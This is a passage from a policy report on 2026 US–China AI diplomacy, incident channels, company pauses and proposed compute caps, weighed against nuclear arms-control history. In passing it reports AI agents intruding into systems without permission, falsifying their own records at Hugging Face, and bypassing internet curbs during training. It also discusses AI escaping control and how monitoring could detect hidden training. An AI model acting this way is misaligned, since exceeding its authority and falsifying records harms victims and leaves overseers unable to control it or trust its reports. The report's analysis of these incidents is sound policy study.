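The incidents only partly explain the agreement with China. The United States and China were already discussing AI at a summit in Beijing on 14 May 2026, a month before the Australian intrusion. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported that they would set up a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV that the two sides had also agreed in principle in May on an incident channel.

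The incidents may have affected what the talks covered. In May the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke about people misusing AI. In September, before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, American negotiators proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). But if Rudd is right, the channel was on the agenda before the public knew of any of these incidents. As with the Limited Test Ban Treaty, the shock probably added urgency to an existing proposal.

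The two countries had tried an AI dialogue before. Xi and President Joe Biden agreed to one in San Francisco in 2023, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss AI's risks and governance. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) makes the headline claim that the countries held their "first AI dialogue" in September 2026, which is true at most of the new series of talks.

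In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also said that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. This was what the two governments could agree on before any of the incidents. The statement probably required little of the United States, which had adopted the same rule in 2022. China had not made such a public commitment before, but there is no evidence that it had planned to let a machine decide.

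### What the governments put in writing

The White House published the American text of the September agreement late on 25 September as a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). It uses the term "super intelligence" (SI), which President Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence" and which, four days later, he ordered American agencies to adopt. Its main sentence, quoted by Stan, establishes a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI". The next exchange was due by November. A second commitment was to create a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

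China's account includes the same two commitments but keeps the older name for the technology. Neither government promised to restrict training, testing or use. The fact sheet does not define an incident, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear what notice each side would give the other.

The table compares this agreement with the others that American officials announced, and with the statement of 2024.

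| Agreement | Form | What it asks for | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Leaders' public statement | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | How to check it |
| Dialogue and incident channel, 25 September 2026 | Fact sheet and matching Chinese account | Talks, and a line for reporting incidents | What counts as an incident, and what a notice must contain |
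| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | Voluntary accord with six companies | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Any penalty for ignoring it |
| Understanding on military AI, 19 November 2026 | Spoken, reported by Bessent | A person involved in every major military operation | What is "major", and what counts as involvement |
| "Joint guardrails", announced 20 November 2026 | Trump's remarks to the press | Nothing specific yet | Contents and date |

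### What the November talks produced

On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that the United States and China were developing an alert channel and planned to exchange methods of testing advanced models. The report was based on a speech Bessent gave to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations on 10 November. The Treasury released the prepared text the same day, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

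In the speech, Bessent described both plans as unfinished. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as saying that the governments "expect to exchange best practices" for testing models before release. He also said they were establishing a direct channel to warn each other promptly of serious incidents. Shi and Liu (2026), in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, also report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that the dialogue was still being set up. EconoTimes notes that Bessent gave no starting date for the channel and no procedure for handling alerts.

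This conflicts with Rudd's statement to CCTV in early October that he understood the channel was already running. Bessent is the better witness, because he had led the American side of the talks about it and spoke a month later. On 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the two governments still had to settle the details, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. Officials may already have been exchanging messages informally, and Rudd may have had this in mind, but neither government had announced a working channel by then.

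The meeting in Shenzhen lasted an hour and covered trade, Iran and many other subjects as well as AI. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. The next day, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed more specifically that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

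This goes further than the 2024 statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons, but the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control of AI in general but no limits on military systems, according to volny.centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The same article raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike. If one approval is enough, an army could let software choose hundreds of targets and still comply. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

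The near-boarding of the merchant ship shows why the definition matters. People were involved at every stage, but an analyst still passed on the chatbot's error. An officer had time to question the report, and doing so prevented the operation. Both militaries are under pressure to shorten that time. Early in 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a strategy for an "AI-first" force. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, says that China's army wants to use AI to act faster than its opponents.

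On 20 November Trump also told reporters that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new step for a president who had argued that regulation would help China win, but reports that he gave no details about them. It says the trip produced agreements to continue discussions rather than concrete changes.

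### What the hotline did

Since September people have often compared the AI channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. That hotline was a pair of teleprinter links, never a telephone, and each government wrote in its own language. Text was less likely to be mistranslated than speech and gave both sides time to think. During the missile crisis, before the hotline existed, some messages took hours to arrive, and Khrushchev announced the withdrawal of his missiles over the radio partly to save time.

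The hotline was first used in a crisis on 5 June 1967, four years after it opened. War broke out that day between Israel and its Arab neighbours, and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, sent President Johnson a message. The two leaders exchanged about 20 messages in six days. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, which Israel said it had mistaken for an Egyptian vessel. American aircraft took off from a carrier towards the ship, and Johnson told Kosygin why, so that the Soviets would not think the United States was joining the war. Two days later Kosygin used the hotline to threaten military action if Israel did not stop fighting, and Johnson moved the American fleet closer to Syria. The hotline helped to prevent a misunderstanding about the aircraft, but it could not settle a conflict in which both governments already understood each other well.

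The two governments added rules in the accidents agreement of 30 September 1971. Each promised to maintain its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Each also had to notify the other immediately in these cases:

- an unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion and create a risk of nuclear war;
- the detection of unidentified objects by its missile warning system, or signs of interference with that system, if this could create such a risk.

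Each side also had to announce in advance any missile launch that would go beyond its own territory toward the other. A companion agreement added satellite links to the hotline. These measures were meant to prevent an accidental war and did not limit any weapons.

It is too early to criticise the AI channel for being slow. The hotline opened on 30 August 1963, 71 days after Washington and Moscow agreed to it, while only 55 days had passed between the White House fact sheet and the Shenzhen meeting. But the 1963 agreement had an annex specifying the routes and equipment. The September fact sheet has nothing comparable, and also lacks the definitions that the two governments did not add to the hotline agreement until 1971.

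### What would make an AI channel useful

Governments owned nuclear missiles and could be expected to know quickly if one went missing or exploded, but companies own most AI agents. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both governments would therefore need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. The governments could agree on a threshold for notifying each other only after those rules were in place.

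The Australian case supports him. Even a perfect line between governments could not have carried a warning before August, because until then OpenAI did not know what its agent had done in June. It then took until 10 September to tell Australia. A reporting duty with a short deadline could have removed most of that later delay, but discovering the agent's actions sooner would have required better monitoring inside the company. The White House accord cannot compel either reporting or monitoring, because a company that ignores it faces no legal penalty.

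In the Hugging Face case, the victim noticed the attack before OpenAI knew it was responsible, so an AI channel should also let a government ask about an attack it has detected. If an American AI agent accidentally shut down a Chinese hospital, Chinese investigators might trace the attack to the United States and suspect the American military. Their government would ask Washington, which would have to find the company responsible and persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack.

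Persuading Beijing would be difficult, because a government that had ordered the attack would deny it too. In 1967 Soviet ships were following the American fleet and could see where it went. An AI company's main evidence would be its own records, and the agents at Hugging Face falsified some of those. China would have good reason to ask for more detail, which the company would have good reason to withhold because it could reveal what its models can do and how to attack them. Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off between transparency and security in weapons inspections. Triolo similarly says that the channel's durability depends on how well it protects sensitive information.

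The threshold matters just as much. Triolo suggests that the channel might cover any agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, expects it to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that closes a hospital. Triolo's threshold would have required the United States to tell China about the Hugging Face incident. Chan's probably would not have, because no physical harm has been reported and the economic damage seems to have been modest. Neither threshold would cover the Australian intrusion, because it did not affect systems in the United States or China.

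A low threshold would give early warning but might produce so many notices that officials stopped reading them carefully. A threshold based on harm would produce few notices, but they would arrive after the damage. The 1971 agreement avoided part of this problem by requiring notice when there was a risk of nuclear war, whether or not anything had exploded. An AI version could require notice whenever an agent enters certain systems, such as hospitals, power grids or military networks, even if it does no harm. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says communication about incidents that affect nuclear command systems should quickly reach the two leaders.

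### What the companies did

The White House accord involves a government, but the companies signed it voluntarily. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined Trump on 29 September. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026) lists the main elements as internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the board. *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, September 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", although no court can enforce it.

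Two of the six had already promised some outside scrutiny. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed his company to hosting independent evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (ANI, September 2026). The accord may add little to what those two already planned. It could matter more for the others, if the auditors get real access. Promises without legal force can last when a powerful group benefits from them, as the weapons laboratories and the Joint Chiefs did from Kennedy's assurances about underground testing. It is not yet clear which group would benefit from the accord in that way.

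The strongest restraint of 2026 came from companies acting alone. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explains in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes pausing the company's riskier training for several weeks and stopping outside tests of hacking ability.

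In September OpenAI went further and stopped most work in which its most capable models use tools, after an agent in training contacted an outside chatbot without permission. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) dates the incident to 20 September. A few days later Reuters (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had also dropped the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

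OpenAI had planned to release the model but shelved the release, which meets this report's definition of constraint more clearly than anything the governments agreed to. But no agreement caused that decision, and the company also had commercial reasons to wait. Customers are unlikely to want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and another break-in could have brought lawsuits. OpenAI presented the pause as temporary from the start, saying it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards.

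Like the informal halt in nuclear testing that began in 1958, these pauses had no outside enforcement. But both nuclear rivals joined that halt, while OpenAI's competitors had no obligation to pause too.

### Whether competition slowed

By the usual signs of competition, the industry as a whole did not slow down. On 3 September, six days after restarting its largest training run, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September (Reuters, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*, September 2026). On 30 September, the day after the accord, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, its new leading model, though it restricted access at first (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, September 2026).

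Investment plans are also rising, but they are weaker evidence of the incidents' effect. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77 percent more than the year before (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). They made most of these plans before the summer, and half-built data centres are hard to cancel within a few weeks. If the incidents reduced investment, the effect would appear in the plans for 2027.

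The American government did not try to slow the companies down. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). He evidently meant the rules and not the technology, since he was still pushing for new data centres in November. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his administration tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent said the understanding on military AI would not affect the competition and that American companies had to keep their lead.

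The chip restrictions may slow Chinese developers, but they are an American policy imposed on a rival, not part of a bargain, and they may even make one harder to reach. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes George Chen, a consultant who attended a business summit in Shenzhen, as saying that farm trade is a much easier subject than AI or chips. He thinks the two governments may want to build trust by starting with something easy.

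### How much the relationship allows

Chris McGuire, a former American national security official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September summit may already have achieved close to the most that relations between the United States and China allow. He argues that the United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Brezhnev refused to accept a permanent American lead in MIRVs for the same reason.

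McGuire nevertheless thinks that talks could help each government understand the risks and build confidence. Others VOA interviewed have similarly modest hopes. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University calls a conversation about risk "the low-hanging fruit", and Sisson believes that even a small agreement could be a foundation for later ones.

The short history of AI diplomacy supports this hope only weakly. The Geneva meeting of 2024 did not produce a lasting dialogue, since the two governments had to agree to establish one again in 2026. But they returned to the subject under a new American president who distrusted regulation, and they added an incident channel. The earlier talks did no visible harm, although relations may have improved for other reasons.

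The negotiators of 1963 named a full test ban as their goal, but officials in Washington have rejected the idea that the AI dialogue should lead to a deeper agreement. In September 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. His promise of joint guardrails a day or so later may signal a change, or he may distinguish between rules he negotiates with Xi and rules an international body imposes.

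Trump has domestic reasons to offer something. KJZZ reports that he faced criticism over a growing number of technology outages, which led him to replace the White House cyber director, and that voters in both parties opposed unrestricted data centre construction. Other governments also want more. Burnham hopes the Group of 20 (G20), a forum of the largest economies, will agree on a safety pact in Manchester in November 2027, but he needs both Washington and Beijing to accept it. Enikos.gr, citing Politico, reported that few people knew what the pact would contain and that Burnham would probably begin with private talks when he took over the G20 presidency in December.

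## What limits on AI would stop and what they would leave open

The agreements of 2026 do not limit what anyone may build, but researchers have drafted agreements that would. Most of the drafts would restrict training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) or the chips that do the arithmetic. Others would stop certain research or ban certain uses. A cap on training compute would probably slow AI considerably, but companies could still get more out of the same compute, and they are already getting better at this quickly.

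### A cap on training compute

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for limits on AI. Four would forbid training runs above a cap, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that training Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The highest cap would have allowed that run, but the lowest would have limited training runs to about 1/500 of its size.

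The lowest cap is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at all intellectual tasks, until someone knows how to make it safe. Their draft treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². They chose low limits because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. People could keep using existing models, including some trained with more compute than the cap allows.

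To enforce the cap, governments would find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and gather them in monitored data centres. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, anywhere else. Inspectors would check whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one (inference). They could measure power use and network traffic, or repeat a declared training run to see whether it gave the same result. If they still had doubts, they could have the chips switched off.

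Such records would also interest spies. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) warns that a series of reports on chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments and how fast a country could expand its computing. This is Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security. Daley thinks AI will make the trade-off harder, because software that is better at spotting a forbidden training run is also better at extracting secrets from the same data. He wants monitoring systems that let the inspected country verify what the inspectors have learned, but he says it is still conjecture whether anyone can build one that works against a hostile government.

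Under the cap, companies could still improve AI by finding better algorithms and better data. They could use more compute on each answer, which can add abilities without a new training run. They could also train an existing model further, though Scher and colleagues would limit this extra training with a separate cap of 10²³ operations. Because the main cap limits the size of each run but not the number of runs, companies could also use spare chips for experiments.

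### How much a freeze would slow AI

Suppose that, without a cap, the compute used in the largest training runs would grow 5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of compute yields, would grow 3-fold. Their product would grow 15-fold a year, or 3,375-fold in three years. If governments capped the largest runs at their current compute, efficiency alone would still raise the product 27-fold over those three years. The race would continue, but the product would be less than 1 percent of what it would have been without the cap.

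The table repeats the calculation with other rates. The last column shows how long developers would need under the freeze to make the progress they would otherwise have made in three years.

| Compute growth without a cap, per year | Efficiency growth, per year | Three years without a cap | Three years under a freeze | Years needed under the freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 3-fold | 3,375-fold | 27-fold | 7.4 |
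| 5-fold | 6-fold | 27,000-fold | 216-fold | 5.7 |
| 2.5-fold | 3-fold | 422-fold | 27-fold | 5.5 |
| 5-fold | 3-fold, but 2-fold under the freeze | 3,375-fold | 8-fold | 11.7 |

These multiples exaggerate the effect on AI's capability, which does not rise in proportion to compute. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, has risen by about 14 points a year while compute has multiplied. This suggests that each doubling of compute adds a similar number of points. The freeze removes 59 percent of the doublings if efficiency rises 3-fold a year and 47 percent if it rises 6-fold, so the index would rise by about 6 or 7 points a year instead of 14.

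Epoch AI's estimate that compute has grown 4-fold to 6-fold a year since 2020 is fairly well established. The rate of efficiency gains is much less certain. The usual 3-fold figure comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models by Ho and colleagues. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to 2.7-fold a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3, so a 6-fold rate is near the top. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also compares individual models that reached the same level with different amounts of compute. It finds reductions of 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10, but calls this method "quite unreliable".

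The two rates are also connected, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that AI companies often use much of their compute for experiments, and that a shortage could slow their research. Some improvements help mainly large models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) contrasts an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency over ten years with a gain of perhaps only 20-fold for very small models. If part of the measured progress came from making models bigger, efficiency would grow more slowly once the largest training runs stopped growing.

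Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, expects caps to have less effect. He examined 36 innovations used in two prominent models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute their inventors had needed. Half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s. But he counted all innovations equally, and a few large ones may matter most. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that a single change of model design produced 72 percent of the efficiency gains, measured in doublings. Barnett also found that the compute required doubled every year among innovations that took significant resources. A freeze would therefore probably slow efficiency research without stopping it.

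Growth in training compute might slow even without a cap. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs, and expects runs to reach the longest worthwhile length, about nine months, around 2027. The leading companies have also been expanding faster than the world's supply of AI chips, and Epoch AI expects this to become harder within a few years. If their training compute grew only as fast as the computing power of the chips sold, 2.5-fold a year, a freeze would prevent much less growth. Governments could then credit a treaty with a slowdown that was coming anyway, as they could with Soviet missile silos in 1972.

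The Interim Agreement also froze the number of launchers but didn't limit how many warheads each missile carried. Soviet ICBMs went from an average of 1 warhead each to 4.4 in thirteen years. A cap on training compute would similarly leave algorithmic efficiency unlimited, and at 3-fold a year, efficiency would rise by the same factor in 16 months. But a compute cap would constrain more at first than the launcher freeze did, because training compute is still growing fast, whereas launcher numbers had almost stopped growing. Adding a limit on algorithmic efficiency later would be harder than adding one on warheads. Each side could observe the other's MIRV tests, but a company can improve an algorithm without anyone outside noticing.

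### Limits on chips and data centres

Governments could also cap chip production or the size of data centres. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) combines controls on the supply of chips with licences and limits built into the hardware, and calls the result a "Compute Pause Button". New chips would be fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC manufactures almost all of those chips, and three firms produce the special memory they need. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track every new AI chip and, as a last resort, halt production.

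Chips that companies already own are harder to find. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner, but identified the buildings housing only 15 percent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a more thorough search might still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Satellites can detect large data centres, mainly by their cooling equipment. In one test, software analysing satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four of the smaller ones in its sample.

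| Size in H100s | Power | What an outsider would see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Large cooling plant, unusual for a building of that size |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Cooling units like those of a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | Nothing distinctive; the chips fit in a 12-metre container |

Gains in algorithmic efficiency make this problem worse every year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that, if efficiency triples each year, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. By 2026 it would take little more than 100. On these figures, a training run that now needs a data centre large enough for satellites to find could fit in one they cannot find in about two years. A government determined to cheat could also disguise a large site, and Koopmanschap and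 Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Others might spread a training run over many small sites or use ordinary consumer chips, which most of these controls would not cover.

### Limits on research

Scher and colleagues would also prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence. They dislike restricting research but think a compute cap would fail without such restrictions, partly because progress can come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of normal progress. Another such jump could suddenly make even a carefully chosen cap far too high.

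It is unclear what inspectors would count. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring people, because only thousands or tens of thousands have the necessary skills. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence services. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had continued the research. These measures might catch a large programme, but a few people could keep a good idea secret. Governments would also be monitoring scientists who had done nothing wrong.

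A narrower rule would halt only automated AI research, in which AI agents design and test improvements to AI. It would target efficiency gains, which a compute cap does not limit and which automation could make much faster. But an agent doing research is an existing model running on chips, so it looks like ordinary inference. Inspectors would have to read its work to tell whether it was improving an AI model or a shop's website, and the company would be reluctant to let them. Companies could also return to human researchers or describe the agents' work as ordinary software engineering.

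### Bans on dangerous uses

The understanding that a human should take part in major military operations is a limit on use, though no text defines it yet. A more ambitious ban might cover AI that can copy itself without permission or carry out serious cyberattacks, both of which Finke (2026) mentions as possibilities in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. Such a ban would address the danger directly, whereas a limit on compute addresses only a proxy for it. But the parties would need tests that developers could not cheat, and Finke points out that nobody has defined levels of capability well enough for that.

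Checking how armies use AI is no easier. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because the same software serves civilian and military purposes and inspectors would need detailed access to both. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would require military systems to use distinct hardware or carry technical markers. Companies might join to keep government contracts. The arrangement would make later limits easier to check but would not impose any itself.

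A ban on using a capability also leaves that capability in place. An army that promises to keep a person in charge of each attack can still build weapons that work without one, and could turn off human control on the first day of a war.

### Why an AI shock might produce only narrow limits

Other disasters give little reason to expect a broad treaty. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island power station in 1979, the United States reformed its own safety rules, but governments signed no new treaty because the harm had stayed inside one country. Chernobyl, which spread fallout across Europe in 1986, led to two conventions within five months. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already had the experts and the standing to draft them. The conventions required governments to report accidents and help one another, but did not limit reactors. The Fukushima accident of 2011 had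 the same official severity rating as Chernobyl but produced only a non-binding plan. After COVID-19, governments took more than three years to agree on a pandemic treaty, which has no direct means of enforcement and does not include the United States.

The main exception is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which has phased out almost all the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Scientists had warned about these chemicals since 1974. By the time they discovered the ozone hole in 1985, a United Nations agency had done preparatory work for an agreement and the manufacturer DuPont had profitable substitutes.

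AI has few of these advantages. It has no equivalent of the IAEA, and in 2026 OpenAI took weeks to discover what its agent had done in Australia. No company can sell a harmless substitute for a more capable model. The next serious incident would therefore probably lead to a narrow measure to address it, much as this year's incidents increased interest in an incident channel.

The hope of a lasting lead is another obstacle to agreement. Daley says that some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting that they were equal and could destroy each other. A government that expects AI to give it a permanent advantage has no such reason to accept limits. Finke puts the American lead over China at only about seven months, but the leader may still hope to make it permanent if AI starts to improve itself. The laggard will suspect that any freeze would preserve the leader's advantage. This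 is why the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear technology.

James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even very advanced AI would not let a country safely attack a nuclear-armed rival. The attacker could not test a disarming strike in advance, and the rival could use decoys or move its weapons. If he is right, losing the AI race would be less disastrous than many people fear. But Karl Mueller, in the same collection, notes that governments act on what they believe about AI, so Fearon's argument helps only if leaders accept it.

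### Why AI might allow broader limits

Governments could check compliance with a limit on AI chips more easily than with many of the limits that the United States and the Soviet Union discussed. Checking a ban on underground tests, for example, required distinguishing small explosions from earthquakes. AI chips come from a handful of factories, and the largest training runs still need buildings that satellites can see. This advantage will shrink as training becomes more efficient.

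A more fundamental difference is that a country's own AI could endanger it. Each superpower's warheads mainly threatened the other, so each wanted to limit its rival's weapons and keep its own. Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, including the country that built it. If leaders believed this, they would have a reason to stop building it even if they did not trust their rival.

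Fear of losing control of AI would also make verification easier. In the earlier example from Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal on a weapon worth 150 units needed a 67 percent chance of detecting cheating. If a government thought there was an even chance that its secret AI would escape its control and be worth nothing, the average value would fall to 75 units, and a 25 percent chance of detection would be enough. If it expected the escape to cause a disaster, it would need even less deterrence.

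Governments do not seem to believe this yet. Scher and colleagues concede that in 2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to stop. The incidents of 2026 showed that companies could lose control of their own agents, and OpenAI responded by shelving a model. But a company might shelve an unreliable agent to avoid losing customers, without believing that it endangers humanity. Even leaders who see the danger, if they expect someone else to build superintelligence anyway, may prefer to build it first and hope to be more careful.

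### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

Some critics think nuclear history is a poor guide to AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and collects the main objections. AI is a general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy, and private companies develop most of it. Software is hard to detect and changes quickly. People also disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas the bombing of Hiroshima left little doubt about the danger of nuclear weapons.

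Hatz accepts these differences but thinks many critics misunderstand the purpose of the comparison. It can supply concepts such as deterrence and warn against failed policies without providing a model to copy. Finding that an IAEA for AI would not work is itself useful. Daley similarly calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic". He uses nuclear history to understand how inspection works, without assuming that Washington and Beijing want what Washington and Moscow wanted.

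Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, use nuclear arms control as their main model despite similar reservations. They give an example of where the model fails. Inspectors under the INF Treaty could distinguish the banned SS-20 from a permitted missile by measuring the neutrons each gave off, but nobody has an instrument that can measure whether an AI system will behave dangerously.

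The objections are strongest against limits on research and use, and weaker against limits on chips, which are physical objects that inspectors can count. But AI's rapid development is a problem for every kind of limit, because the technology may change during the years it takes to negotiate a treaty.

### When a limit should end

Most proposals for limits on AI include little about when the limits should be lifted. Finke examines this question for an assumed agreement between China and the members of NATO to cap training compute. None of the earlier treaties Finke surveys, including the ABM Treaty, START I and the Montreal Protocol, specifies an achievement that would end the treaty. Their provisions on ending mainly describe how a dissatisfied country may withdraw.

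The aim matters because countries could agree on a cap for different reasons. One might fear AI that escapes human control, another engineered pandemics and a third mass unemployment. They would then disagree about when it was safe to lift the cap. Finke therefore recommends:

- a term of five years, during which a new organisation proposes conditions for raising the cap;
- conditions that cover AI outside human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption;
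- a choice between a two-year extension and termination if the parties cannot agree on the conditions;
- a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

The notice period is based on the fastest construction of a major data centre so far, which took about four months. If a country outside the agreement acquired enough chips to catch up, the members would have time to respond. Finke considers raising the cap only if there have been no AI incidents, but sees two flaws in this condition. Safe behaviour by limited models is weak evidence of how stronger ones would behave, and anyone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident on purpose.

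The plan has a gap because it deals mainly with when to raise the cap. Finke recognises that a cap alone would not pause AI. If efficiency rose 3-fold a year, a model trained at the cap in the fifth year would match one trained today with 243 times as much compute. At 6-fold, the figure would be 7,776. To hold capability steady, the parties would have to lower the cap repeatedly while the new organisation was still working out when to raise it. Scher and colleagues would let the parties change their thresholds, but each reduction would need new agreement from governments whose companies stood to lose.

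### Whether a narrow first agreement would help

The most far-reaching nuclear treaties came 24 to 33 years after the Limited Test Ban Treaty. Limits on AI cannot wait that long. Daley notes that experts spent two decades designing the monitoring system for a full test ban, and he wants AI researchers to work in short cycles and revise as they go. Scher and colleagues also want to start with openness and confidence-building and add limits in stages. But they warn that once someone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe, governments would have to control who runs it as well as who trains new ones. Similarly, a proposed ban on MIRV tests lost most of its value in 1970, once the United States had finished its main test series.

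The Montreal Protocol shows that a modest agreement can grow into a strong one, since its design let governments tighten the first limits. But industry had substitutes to sell and governments broadly wanted the same result, and neither is true of AI.

A narrow agreement could do harm if it gave the public the impression that governments had dealt with the problem. The concessions made to obtain it might do more harm. Kennedy won the military's support for the test ban by promising a strong programme of underground tests. If a government won its companies' support for a compute cap by funding efficiency research or automated research, it would speed up the part of the race that the cap left open.

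The most useful first step would probably be a shared record of where AI chips are, with a duty to report large training runs. This would not stop anyone from building anything, and it would expose some secrets. But almost any later limit would depend on the record, and a government could not easily reconstruct it after companies had spread their chips over thousands of small sites. A fixed cap with no date for revision would be worse, because it might look strict for years after it had stopped constraining anyone.
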